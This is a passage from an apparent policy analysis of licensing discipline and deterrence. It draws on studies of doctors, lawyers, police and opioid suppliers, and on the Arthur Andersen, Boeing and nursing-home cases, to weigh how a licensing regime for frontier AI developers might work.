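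Moving between states can raise or lower the count of repeat offenders. When one state disciplines a doctor or lawyer, other states where that person is licensed may impose matching discipline, so one course of misconduct can look like several. The Washington study says that many of its repeat offenders were caught in this "reciprocity" loop. Jay Rosenberg practised law without authorisation in Virginia for eight years, in thousands of matters, and several jurisdictions, including Minnesota, disbarred him for it.

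A practitioner can also move to a place where nobody knows about the first offence. Wyoming revoked the licence of John Henry Schneider, a neurosurgeon with a long history of botched operations, after he killed a patient with a combination of prescribed drugs. He still had a licence in Montana, and the veterans' hospital in Iowa City broke its own rules to hire him. He botched more operations there before he resigned. A researcher with only Wyoming's files would have seen that a dangerous surgeon was removed, but not that he botched operations elsewhere afterwards.

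The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database, was set up to collect records of board discipline, hospital discipline and malpractice payments from the whole country. Patients and journalists can't look up individual doctors in it. Boards can, but Allensworth reports that only three pay the extra $2 per licence holder for automatic alerts.

Some evidence suggests that easier movement attracts weaker lawyers. *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Mobility* (2024) found that letting experienced lawyers from elsewhere skip a state's bar exam raised the number of experienced lawyers getting a new licence by 38%, and that the additional lawyers faced more professional discipline. Some may have been leaving a bad record behind, while others may have been less able, since the additional lawyers also tended to have graduated from less selective law schools.

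Finally, many studies stop too soon. PBI mentions one with an average follow-up of about two years, barely longer than Washington took to impose a second sanction after a complaint. Even a five-year study would have missed 64 complaints against 27 of the Washington repeat offenders, which came six to ten years after their first discipline. Of those complaints, 55% led to another sanction.

These distortions don't cancel out in any predictable way. Broken orders and matching discipline inflate the figures, while undetected offences, removals and short follow-up mostly lower them. The Florida result is probably more reliable than most because the lawyers' sanctions were at least ten years old. Few of those lawyers can still have been on probation, so probation violations are unlikely to explain much of the tenfold gap.

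### Where disciplined practitioners go to work

A sanction can also change someone's work setting, which may affect whether they reoffend. In *Professional Discipline and the Labor Market*, Rozema (2024) matched employment data for 672,000 American lawyers in 2012 and 2020 to records of public discipline since 1990. Disciplined lawyers were more likely than similar lawyers without a disciplinary record to work in firms with limited oversight and in fields where clients know little about the law, such as criminal and family work.

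This seems to be partly because employers pay attention to records even if clients don't. In the working paper, disciplined lawyers at midsize and large firms were a third more likely to leave than their colleagues. Disciplined lawyers were especially likely to leave if they were junior or if nobody else at their firm had a record. Rozema found suggestive evidence that firms were protecting their reputations and treating discipline as a sign of what kind of lawyer someone was. Disciplined lawyers who stayed in firms tended to cluster in the same ones.

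Disciplined doctors follow a similar path. Insurers may drop them, and a doctor on probation in Tennessee can't supervise nurse practitioners or physician assistants, which makes the doctor less valuable to a group practice. The employers still willing to hire them often struggle to attract anyone else. One in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons has a record of serious discipline, eight times the rate among all doctors in the state. The health economist David Hyman and his co-authors found a few Illinois hospitals with very high proportions of both disciplined doctors and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

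Allensworth, whose book supplies these examples, argues that the new setting makes further misconduct more likely. A doctor working alone for cash has no hospital committee or insurance auditor checking the work. Low fees also encourage practitioners to rush. A doctor who earns $50 a visit has to see many patients, and a lawyer who gets a flat $3,000 to defend a murder case has little reason to spend months investigating.

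A light sanction could plausibly leave the public worse off by moving a practitioner from a supervised job to an unsupervised one. But the effect may be modest. Only 12% of the sole practitioners with a disciplinary record had moved into solo practice after their discipline, so most were presumably working alone already. In Washington, 53% of repeat offenders practised alone, compared with 7% of all clinicians. This doesn't show whether working alone makes clinicians reoffend or only makes a first sanction more likely, because the comparison group is all clinicians, not those disciplined once.

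Sole practitioners may also find it harder to defend themselves. A study of more than 2,000 California cases, quoted in The Practice, found that having a lawyer made discipline less likely and less severe. If large firms pay for better lawyers, some of their members will have clean records for that reason alone.

Disciplined practitioners often end up serving people who are badly placed to complain. Prisoners can't choose another doctor, and a defendant with a court-appointed lawyer may not know what good representation looks like. Some of the apparent success of practitioners who return could therefore come from their move to places where the licensing body is less likely to learn of misconduct.

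### How much weight to give a record

Licensing bodies are right to treat an earlier sanction as a warning. The expert panel convened by McIntosh and colleagues recommends that medical boards consider revocation when a doctor repeatedly commits lesser wrongs, especially after attempts at remediation. The panel reasoned that past behaviour is the best predictor of future behaviour unless something effective intervenes. According to California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*, Grant and Alfred similarly wanted boards to offer rehabilitation to doctors who could improve and to revoke the licences of those who kept incurring penalties.

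That seems sensible for a doctor who repeats the same misconduct or commits worse misconduct, but it would be a poor rule for every second sanction, because many are for violations of board orders. Boards following the panel's advice would also need good records of complaints they had closed without action, since a pattern of minor wrongdoing may appear only in those records.

When the relative risk is high but the yearly rate is low, minor precautions are easier to justify than drastic ones. The Washington study suggests that a medical consultant contact any doctor who has drawn three complaints, before any disciplinary action. Most of those phone calls would turn out to be unnecessary, but they would do little harm compared with an unnecessary revocation, which ends a career.

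A board cannot tell from any of these studies whether its sanctions work. Doctors who are reprimanded, suspended or not sanctioned at all differ from one another to begin with, so their later records would differ even if the sanctions had no effect. If 35% of disciplined doctors are sanctioned again, the rate might have been 60% or 30% had they not been disciplined the first time.

Medical boards could learn more about the effects of sanctions by studying how inconsistently they impose them. Grant and Alfred found that sanctions varied widely even for similar violations. This is unfair to doctors, but it can help researchers. When similar cases happen to go to strict and lenient panels, any later difference between the two groups of doctors is more likely to come from the sanction itself.

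It would also help to examine practitioners' work directly instead of waiting for another complaint. CPEP, an organisation that assesses and retrains doctors, studied more than 2,000 patient chart reviews for doctors whom boards had ordered into monitoring for substandard care. Those who had first completed a full assessment and education programme were significantly less likely to keep giving substandard care. They may have been more willing to begin with, but the result doesn't depend on whether a patient complained.

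A licensing body for frontier AI developers would have to rely on direct inspection, because there are too few companies to calculate a meaningful reoffending rate. It would also have to decide whether to keep records on companies, individual managers or both. A company's record might show a single failure from years ago, even though the managers responsible had since moved to a rival with a clean record.

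## Whether the threat of losing a licence deters

Studies of reoffending follow people whom a licensing body has already caught, so they measure specific deterrence, which is the effect of a sanction on the later conduct of the person who received it. But most practitioners never face discipline, and the main benefit of a power to revoke licences may be general deterrence, which is the misconduct they avoid because that power exists. General deterrence is harder to measure because nobody records the violations that people decided against.

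### The basic calculation

Economists usually start from a 1968 article by Gary Becker, who treated a potential offender as someone weighing a gain against a risk. For a licence holder, the gain from a violation, *g*, might be cash from improper prescriptions or the money saved by skipping a safety test. The possible loss, *L*, might be the income they would miss during a suspension.

The holder suffers that loss only if the regulator detects the violation and then acts on it. If *p* is the probability of detection and *q* is the probability that the regulator acts once it knows, the expected loss is *p* × *q* × *L*. A licence holder who cares only about money, and treats a 10% risk of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $10, will comply when

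*g* < *p* × *q* × *L*

Many versions of this model combine *p* and *q* into one probability of punishment. Separating them is useful for licences because regulators often learn of misconduct but take no action against the licence. American medical boards, for example, never disciplined most of the doctors whom hospitals or malpractice payers had reported for sexual misconduct.

The three terms multiply, so even a huge potential loss deters very little if *q* is close to zero. Deterrence also depends on what the licence holder believes these values to be, so a regulator that quietly becomes stricter adds no deterrence until licence holders notice.

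### A licence as a bond

A licence works a little like what economists call a bond, a deposit that its holder forfeits for bad behaviour. The holder of a licence hands over no money at the start, but would lose the extra income it brings in later years if it were revoked. Gary Becker and George Stigler applied the same idea to police officers and other enforcers in 1974, arguing that paying them more than they could earn elsewhere would make dismissal costly and bribes less tempting.

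Suppose a doctor earns $200,000 a year more than she could without a licence. Discounted at 3% a year, that extra income is worth about $3 million today if she has 20 years left to work, and about $380,000 if she has two. The threat of revocation should therefore deter doctors less when they are near retirement. It should also deter someone less if they hold a second licence in another state or expect to be reinstated quickly.

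A company that loses its licence also loses the future profit that depends on it. A profitable developer therefore has a lot to lose, while one that is running out of money may have almost nothing. If a struggling developer's survival depends on releasing a model before a rival does, it might reasonably take a risk that a richer company would avoid.

A large bond achieves little if nobody forfeits it. Schanzenbach (2022) found in *Policing the Police* that American police officers earn 15.5% more than comparable private-sector workers and stay with their employers 74% longer. A typical police pension of $50,000 a year from age 55 is worth almost $1 million at retirement. He argues that such compensation makes sense only if officers can lose out through dismissal, demotion or poorer chances of promotion, and that union contracts and civil service laws have made those penalties rare. In the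 model's terms, officers have a high *L* and a low *q*.

Complaints in Chicago give some support to this argument. New officers there are on probation for 13 months, when the department can easily dismiss them. Complaints are low at first, rise over the first two years, and stay high for about three more before declining. Officers with three to five years' experience receive more than twice as many complaints as those with ten to twelve, after adjusting for the district they work in. Schanzenbach thinks probation explains the low numbers at the start. But probationers also have closer supervision and more limited assignments, so the threat of dismissal may be only part of the reason.

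### A worked example for a company

Suppose an AI developer with revenue of $50 billion a year releases a model without a required test. The regulator has a 10% chance of detecting the violation and could impose a 19-day suspension, which would cost the developer about $2.6 billion in revenue. These figures are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Chance that the regulator acts, *q* | Expected lost revenue | Expected lost profit, at 40 cents per dollar of revenue |
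|---|---|---|
| 100% | $260 million | $104 million |
| 50% | $130 million | $52 million |
| 5% | $13 million | $5 million |

If skipping the test would earn the developer an extra $50 million, it should comply when the regulator is certain to act and skip the test when the chance of action is only 5%, even though the law sets the same suspension in both cases.

The last column is included because lost revenue overstates lost profit. A suspended developer would need less computing power, and some customers would only postpone their purchases. The 40 cents is another assumption, and it could be too low if many customers switched permanently to a rival.

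If *q* is 5%, a $130 million fine that the regulator always imposed after detecting a violation would have the same expected cost as the suspension, which costs 20 times as much when it happens. A regulator that would hesitate to cut off millions of customers might do better with a smaller penalty it would be willing to use.

A fixed fine takes a larger share of revenue from a small developer than from a large one, while the revenue lost to a suspension varies with the size of the company. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $125 million fine would take a quarter of the year's revenue, whereas a 19-day suspension would take $26 million. A suspension also stops the dangerous product while the developer fixes it, but a company that pays a fine may carry on as before and treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

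Raising the penalty also makes concealment more valuable. If the regulator always acts on what it detects, a developer that halves its chance of detection from 10% to 5% reduces its expected loss by $130 million. It could spend a good deal on lawyers, or avoid writing things down, and still be better off. Heavy sanctions therefore need to come with inspection powers and some credit for companies that report their own failures.

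### How likely regulators are to act

The actual values of *p* and *q* are mostly guesswork. Piquero, Meitl and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Lawyer Misconduct*, report that people filed 116,384 complaints against American lawyers in 2011 and that 4,174 lawyers received public sanctions, or 3.6 per 100 complaints. This ratio should not be treated as an estimate of *q*, because many complaints do not describe any violation.

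Their own sample consisted of 213 complaints that the Florida state bar had resolved in 2001–2002, deliberately including many that staff had sent to a grievance committee. The committee recommended some kind of sanction in 70 (60%) of the 117 such cases with complete records. A lawyer whose case looks serious to the bar's staff therefore faces a much higher risk than the 3.6% figure implies. But many of those sanctions would have been milder than suspension or disbarment, so *q* for losing a licence must be lower than 60%.

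The overall risk for doctors who overprescribed opioids also appears to have been small. According to Drug Policy Facts' *Prosecutions and Administrative Reviews Of Physicians*, 725 doctors faced criminal charges or administrative review for offences involving opioid prescribing between 1998 and 2006. That is one in 954 of the doctors treating patients, or roughly one in 8,600 each year. Most doctors were doing nothing wrong, so the risk to a doctor who was selling prescriptions was surely higher, but such a doctor would rarely have seen a colleague charged or reviewed.

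A study by Ece Kaynak and Hatim Rahman, described by Kellogg Insight, found that strict discipline was rare even when these cases reached a medical board. According to Medical Xpress (2024), they found this was because strict discipline took a lot of time and regulators held different information, which left gaps that guilty doctors could exploit. Board members also shared the doctors' professional beliefs and sympathised with those who showed remorse. A doctor who knows that showing remorse helps can expect to lower *q* even after getting caught.

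### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment. Research on ordinary crime suggests that people don't respond this way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the evidence that more certain punishment deters crime is much more consistent than the evidence that more severe punishment does, and that lengthening already long prison sentences deters little. A 2017 review by the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary found stronger evidence that crime responds to policing and job prospects than that it responds to harsher sentences.

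One likely reason is that people care much less about distant losses than about immediate ones. A tenth year in prison means little to someone deciding whether to commit a crime tonight. Offenders may also not know what the sentence is.

This finding is often applied too broadly. Nagin's evidence on certainty is almost entirely about the risk of arrest, which corresponds to *p*. Little of it concerns the chance that conviction or punishment follows, which is closer to *q*. That *q* matters too is an inference, but it seems a reasonable one, since an inspector who finds violations and never acts on them is unlikely to deter anyone for long.

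Reliable punishment does not always deter. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave people on criminal probation frequent drug tests and a short, immediate spell in jail for each violation, and early results were very good. But in a randomised trial at four sites on the US mainland, published in 2016, the approach did not reduce new arrests overall.

The lessons may also differ for licences. Severity could matter more, because moving from a reprimand to a suspension is a much bigger step than adding a year to a long prison sentence. Large companies also employ people to estimate legal risks, which should make them behave more like Becker's calculating offender than like a teenager stealing a car. A large penalty would then deter them more, but they would also notice if the regulator never used it.

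### Evidence from police discipline

There seems to be no convincing study of whether a greater risk of losing a licence makes doctors or lawyers who have never been disciplined behave better. Piquero and colleagues found virtually no empirical research on misconduct and sanctions in the legal profession.

State boards disciplined about 0.06% of doctors a year in the mid-1960s and 0.14% in 1981, and Law and Hansen cite a federation estimate that the rate then rose eightfold by the mid-1990s. If the threat of discipline deters misconduct, doctors' conduct should have improved as the rate rose, but nobody has a matching series for misconduct to show whether it did. Rozema found that hiding old disciplinary records had no effect on lawyers' reoffending, but those lawyers could still lose their licences, so the finding doesn't settle whether that threat deters.

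The closest causal studies of professional discipline concern police officers. In *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?*, Rozema and Schanzenbach (2023) used Chicago data and found strong evidence that an officer's misconduct, measured by other civilian allegations, fell after the authorities upheld an allegation against the officer. They found no evidence that the fall occurred because the officer had moved to desk duty or stopped doing much police work. They favour the explanation that officers behaved better because of oversight and worry about promotion, pay and desirable assignments.

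*The Impact of Internal Oversight on Arrest and Use of Force* (Mikdash, 2023) found, by contrast, that in another large city neither investigations nor sanctions, including suspension, changed how often officers used force or made arrests. Dispatchers there had to send the nearest officer to each emergency call, so officers could not respond to an investigation by choosing easier calls. Mikdash compared officers just before and after someone filed a complaint, and compared investigated officers with others over time.

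Mikdash's estimates rule out a fall of more than 25% in the use of force, but not a smaller one. The complaints also differed from Chicago's. About three-quarters were of kinds that probably came from inside the department, such as neglect of duty or gossiping. Only 1% of the complaints that investigators upheld were about excessive force, and 63% of upheld complaints led to counselling. Counselling for gossiping gives an officer little reason to use less force. Her study is therefore good evidence that ordinary discipline in that city did not reduce violence, but weaker evidence about the effect of serious penalties for violence.

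*The Effect of Sanctions on Police Misconduct* (2014) reports that officers who received more severe sanctions were more likely than unsanctioned officers to have another complaint upheld. It suggests that officers may have rebelled against a system they thought was unfair. But departments, like medical boards, presumably give the harshest sanctions to the people most likely to offend again, which could also explain the result.

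Discipline can probably change the behaviour of the person who receives it, especially when it concerns that behaviour and threatens something the person values. The Chicago study is encouraging because the penalties that seem to have mattered were fairly ordinary. It doesn't show how officers who never had an allegation upheld responded to the threat of discipline.

### Evidence from opioid suppliers

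Studies of opioid suppliers come closer to testing the effect of losing a licence, because the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can suspend or revoke a doctor's or pharmacy's registration to handle controlled drugs.

Soliman (2025), in *Disrupting drug markets*, used differences in when and where the agency acted against doctors between 2006 and 2014 to estimate the effect on opioid dispensing. Action against a single doctor reduced dispensing across the county by 10%. The reduction grew over time, and supply in neighbouring areas did not rise to replace it.

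A tenth of a county's supply is a lot for one doctor, but prescribing was very concentrated. About 1% of the doctors who prescribed opioids accounted for nearly half of all doses, according to *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (2025), an American Economic Association interview with Soliman. Much of the fall must therefore have come from the loss of the doctor's own prescriptions. Soliman thinks the continued decline may reflect disrupted supply networks. Other doctors may also have become more careful, but we can't tell from the county total how much of the fall was due to them.

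Donahoe's *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis* comes closer to separating these effects. He matched detailed records of opioid shipments to DEA actions that shut down 540 suppliers between 2006 and 2014: 401 prescribers, 125 pharmacies or pharmacists, and 14 distribution facilities. For every 100 doses a closed pharmacy would have sold, supply in its county fell by 146. The closure itself accounts for 100 of those doses, and Donahoe attributes the other 46 to nearby pharmacies cutting back after seeing what had happened.

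This is probably the best evidence that taking away one licence can deter other licence holders. But Soliman found that pharmacy closures, unlike action against doctors, raised sales in nearby counties, offsetting the local decrease. If drug seekers stopped travelling to a county once its most lenient pharmacy had closed, other pharmacies there might lose business without becoming more cautious. Donahoe's figure of 46,000 doses may therefore partly reflect customers going elsewhere.

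Suppliers also reacted before they lost anything. Donahoe found that they cut their opioid supply sharply after the first sign of trouble, typically a search warrant, though many did not close until later. Fear of the coming sanction may explain this, but a raid can also disrupt a business directly.

Large companies may be harder to deter. The DEA acted against three Cardinal Health distribution facilities in 2006 and 2007, let them reopen after a settlement in 2008, and acted against a Cardinal Health facility again in 2012. After the crackdown, several affected companies spent millions on lobbying, and in 2016 Congress raised the standard of proof the agency had to meet to shut down a distributor. In terms of the model, these companies had found a way to lower *q* for future violations.

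Reducing supply also has limits. Soliman found that heroin overdoses rose by 50% after action against doctors, though for each additional heroin death there were two fewer deaths from prescription opioids. Donahoe found no increase in heroin deaths. The two agree that total overdose deaths fell, but customers of a suspended business can turn to a more dangerous supplier. Some customers of a suspended AI developer might likewise switch to an open-weight model with fewer safeguards.

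### Deterrence and incapacitation

A licensing body can reduce misconduct without deterring anybody. A surgeon who loses a licence and stops operating can't injure more patients in surgery. This effect is called incapacitation, and it works best when a few people cause much of the harm and nobody is ready to replace them.

In Donahoe's model of the opioid market, closing one practice would achieve little if every doctor were equally willing to write improper prescriptions, because patients would go to the next doctor, but it would end the supply if only one doctor were willing. The large local effects suggest that the actual market was closer to the second case.

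Complaints against police also seem to be concentrated among a few officers. In Chicago, 5% of officers account for a third of complaints, even after allowing for where and when they worked. Schanzenbach argues that removing the worst officers could therefore have an outsized effect on serious misconduct. If a department could replace exactly that 5% with officers typical of the rest of the force, complaints would fall by about 30%.

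But a department has to choose whom to remove before it knows who will cause trouble. A study quoted in the Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, a list of research using Chicago complaint data, found that removing officers whose problems were predictable would be unlikely to reduce complaints by much. It concluded that systems for spotting risky officers should aim above all to deter misconduct. This conflicts with Schanzenbach's position less than it seems to, because Schanzenbach is mainly concerned with serious misconduct, and the rare officer who kills someone may matter more than many ordinary complaints.

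For AI developers, incapacitation would be more dependable than deterrence while a suspension lasted, provided the regulator could enforce it. Stopping a company from offering a dangerous model prevents harm through that service even if every other developer ignores the example. Suspension wouldn't help with a model the public had already downloaded, so preventing harm from such models would depend mostly on deterring developers before release.

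### When the threat fails

The model assumes that people know the risk, judge it sensibly and can act on their judgement. A doctor with an addiction may know that using drugs at work could end their career and do it anyway. Physician health programmes combine frequent testing with treatment, which a larger *L* cannot replace.

Overconfidence can also weaken deterrence. In Donahoe's model, some pharmacies fill suspicious prescriptions because they believe they won't get caught, or that they could avoid prosecution if they were. Customers whom cautious pharmacies turn away then go to the overconfident ones. A threat that works on most licence holders can therefore make violations more profitable for those who ignore it. An AI developer might similarly win customers by offering a capability that more cautious rivals withhold.

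Other people don't realise they are doing anything risky. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, once wrote to prescribers to tell them how much more of certain addictive drugs they prescribed than their peers. The Partnership to End Addiction's *Warnings to Doctors About Overprescribing Addictive Drugs Doesn’t Slow Them Down* reports that researchers had identified 1,525 prescribers whose patients filled, on average, about five times as many of these prescriptions as their peers' patients did. After 90 days, those who had received the letter were prescribing no differently from those who hadn't.

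A later trial, reported by Adam Sacarny and colleagues in 2018, had more success. Heavy prescribers of quetiapine, an antipsychotic, received letters that compared them with their peers and said Medicare was reviewing their prescribing. Prescribing fell by about 11% over nine months compared with a control group. The trial also differed from the earlier one in using repeated letters and a different drug, so the mention of a review can't fully explain its greater success. Still, a warning probably works better when the recipient believes they are being monitored.

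The threat of losing a licence could encourage an AI developer to test its models more thoroughly and find dangers it might otherwise miss. It could also discourage testing, since a test that reveals a dangerous capability creates a record that a regulator may later use against the company. A licensing body would need to require the tests in advance and treat a missing result as a violation, so that a developer could not protect its licence by choosing not to test.

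## When the licence holder is a company

A large company has good reasons to doubt that a licensing body would ever revoke its licence.

### Why revocation is harder to use

When a medical board revokes a doctor's licence, most of the harm falls on the doctor, because other doctors can usually take on the patients. When a regulator shuts down a company, employees who had nothing to do with the misconduct lose their jobs, and every customer needs a replacement at the same time. If the company has only one or two rivals, customers may not find a replacement.

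Fault is also harder to assign in a company. One employee may have misled an inspector, while another cut the testing budget and a third set a deadline that nobody could meet safely. A company can behave very badly even if no single person in it knew enough to be guilty of a crime. The managers with the most influence over what happened may resign before the regulator acts, leaving their successors to bear the sanction.

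Sometimes the regulator itself depends on the company. It may rely on the company's engineers to carry out inspections, or belong to a government that buys the company's products.

All of this makes revocation less likely, which lowers the chance of action in the deterrence inequality even when the company has a lot to lose. Part of the problem is that the regulator's incentives change after a violation. Beforehand, the regulator wants the company to believe that it would lose its licence. Afterwards, revocation would hurt customers whom the regulator is supposed to protect, so the regulator has a reason to back down. A company that understands this can reduce its risk of revocation by becoming harder to replace. Small companies get less protection this way. For example, few people depended on Cruise's robotaxis when California suspended its permits in 2023.

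### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five accounting firms that audited most large American companies, with about 28,000 employees in the United States and $9.3 billion in revenue. One of its clients was Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen staff had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents that October, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began asking questions.

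In March 2002 federal prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen itself with obstructing justice, and a jury convicted it on 15 June. Andersen gave up its licences to practise public accounting on 31 August.

The audit firm lost almost everything else before it lost its licences. Hundreds of clients left before the verdict, because a company gains little from having an accused auditor vouch for its accounts. SEC rules also bar convicted felons from auditing public companies. The clients' departure worked like an interim suspension, except that no tribunal had ordered it or could lift it.

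In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen's staff knew they were doing wrong. The ruling did not prove the firm innocent, and prosecutors could have tried it again. By then its audit business was gone, and they did not retry the case.

It isn't clear that the public gained much from Andersen's collapse. In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004), Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey found that Andersen's clients were no more likely than other large audit firms' clients to have to correct their accounts later. Many of its partners moved to the remaining four firms and took clients with them, so some of the same people went on auditing the same companies. However, Andersen had already paid $7 million in 2001 to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection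 company, and that penalty hadn't been enough.

The collapse also made a repeat less likely, because another closure would have left only three large firms. In 2005 KPMG, one of the surviving four, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million and an outside monitor, and KPMG kept its audit practice.

They may have generalised too much from Andersen's collapse. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff looked for other examples and found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. An auditor depends almost entirely on its reputation, so a criminal charge is unusually dangerous to it. A company whose customers mainly want a working product could probably survive one.

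### Boeing's aircraft

US authorities have sanctioned Boeing repeatedly since 2019 but have never stopped it from making aircraft. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots were unfamiliar with changes Boeing had made to a flight-control system, according to the federal appeals court in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

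The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months. The FAA also lets a unit inside Boeing act on its behalf, including by issuing the airworthiness certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery. It stopped the unit from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the larger 787 in 2022 (FAA, 2026).

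On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same type (FAA, *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, 2024). Later that month it set out the inspections the aircraft had to pass before flying again, and refused to let Boeing expand production until the company had dealt with its quality problems (FAA, 2024).

| Restriction | Start | Easing |
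|---|---|---|
| Boeing may not certify its own 737 MAX aircraft | 2019 | Alternate weeks from September 2025, every week from July 2026 |
| Boeing may not certify its own 787 aircraft | 2022 | Alternate weeks from September 2025, every week from July 2026 |
| Limit on 737 MAX production | January 2024, at 38 a month | Raised in steps to 47 a month in 2026 |

The production figures come from Funk (2026), *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. Even a cap on production hurt other companies. The day after the FAA announced it, Southwest Airlines said it expected fewer new aircraft that year, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*. But Southwest could keep flying the aircraft it had, and Boeing's production staff kept their jobs.

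The FAA returned Boeing's power to issue certificates in an unusually sensible way. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks so the FAA could compare their findings. After eight months of similar results, the FAA restored the power in full. Those results are much better evidence than a promise to improve, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and both sets of inspectors could have missed the same defects.

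The FAA had its own reason to want the arrangement to succeed. It said that handing back the power to issue some certificates would free its inspectors to watch aircraft being assembled, where they could find problems earlier (FAA, 2025). Removing a delegated power from a company therefore takes up the regulator's staff time for as long as the sanction lasts, which puts pressure on the regulator to end it.

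Boeing is growing again. In May 2026, the FAA approved production of 47 aircraft a month (Catchpole and Shepardson, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, 2026). It certified the smallest version of the 737 MAX in August, after what it called almost a decade of review (FAA, 2026), and the largest in October (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). Boeing still can't deliver aircraft from its new 737 assembly line until it completes an FAA audit (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

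### Boeing's broken agreement

The criminal case against Boeing ran alongside the FAA's restrictions and was much less effective. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about the flight-control system. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise to drop a charge if the company meets certain conditions for a set period, much as a medical board might stay a suspension. Boeing admitted the facts and promised a programme to prevent and detect fraud. The agreement did not require an independent monitor.

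The panel blew off the Alaska Airlines jet two days before the agreement's three-year term ended. On 14 May 2024 the Department of Justice announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design and enforce the programme, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

This should have been an easy case for imposing the deferred penalty, because Boeing had signed a confession and agreed that the department alone would decide whether it was in breach. But in July 2024 the department offered a plea deal with probation and a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it that December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the choice of monitor. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute at all. The new deal was worth $1.1 billion, including fines and compensation for victims' families (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash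 Case*, 2025). Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor.

O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. In his order in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, he called the department's fear of losing at trial "unserious" and agreed with the families that the deal did not secure enough accountability. But the law required him to defer to prosecutors acting in good faith. He had inadvertently cleared the way for this deal, which included no monitor, by rejecting an earlier one with a weak monitor. The appeals court denied the families' challenge in March 2026 and declined to rehear the case in May, according to Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

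Nobody at Boeing has gone to prison for the crashes. Prosecutors tried one employee, a technical pilot, who mainly argued that he was a scapegoat for the company's wider failures. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that in August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a suit that tried to hold directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the Alaska Airlines accident. The company's leaders could presumably blame the employees below them.

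### Nursing homes that relapse

The US government is unsurprisingly reluctant to close Boeing, since the company has only one large rival. It is also reluctant to close the worst of the country's nursing homes, of which there are about 15,000.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public health insurance programmes on which most US nursing homes depend. CMS places 88 homes with very poor records, about 0.6% of the total, in its Special Focus Facility programme. Inspectors visit these homes every six months, about twice as often as usual. A home graduates after two consecutive good inspections. One that fails to improve can lose its federal funding, which usually forces it to close.

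The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported in *CMS's Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (2025) that of 495 homes that graduated from the program between 2013 and 2022, 318 (64%) had another serious violation within three years. Of those 318 homes, 38% had put residents in immediate danger of serious harm and 22% had failed to meet requirements for preventing abuse.

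The true three-year rate is probably higher than 64%, because some recent graduates had not yet had three years to fail. The inspector general separately compared staffing at 363 homes three years after they graduated, and 259 (71%) had relapsed. However, the audit measured graduates against the programme's own standard, not against similar homes that never entered it. Since CMS picks homes when their records are at their worst, some would have improved for a while without the programme and then slipped back.

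CMS rarely carried out its threat to end funding. According to the companion data in HHS OIG's *Special Focus Facility Program Nursing Homes, 2013–2022* (2025), it ended funding for 25 of the 645 homes that took part during the decade, or about 4%. Some others closed before it could do so. Officials told the inspector general that they worried about moving frail residents far from their families. One home spent more than five years in the programme and had 195 violations before CMS ended its funding.

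Fines made up 57% of the penalties CMS put into effect. Homes that paid fines paid a median total of $9,750, which a home might reasonably regard as cheaper than hiring another nurse. One home received 11 fines in just over three years and no other penalty. CMS's policy requires more severe penalties after repeated serious violations, but CMS did not escalate in a quarter of these cases.

Homes that kept their improvements averaged 3.87 hours of nursing per resident per day, compared with 3.56 in homes that relapsed. Nurses are a continuing expense, so an owner who adds them to pass two inspections has a reason to cut them afterwards. Ownership also seems to matter. Seven owners had at least 10% of their homes in the programme, compared with 4.1% for owners overall, but CMS says it has no authority to act against a group of homes with the same owner.

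CMS tightened the rules in October 2022, too late for the audit to test the effect. It now monitors homes for three years after they graduate from the program and considers termination after two inspections that find immediate danger. But CMS's *Revisions to the Special Focus Facility (SFF) Program* (2026) still lists access to care as a reason to hold back from termination. It also tells states to consider residents' falls when choosing between homes, replacing the earlier version's instruction to consider staffing. The inspector general had advised CMS to use more non-financial penalties and to consider who owns a home. CMS rejected both recommendations, and HHS OIG closed them unimplemented in mid-2026.

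### Responsive regulation

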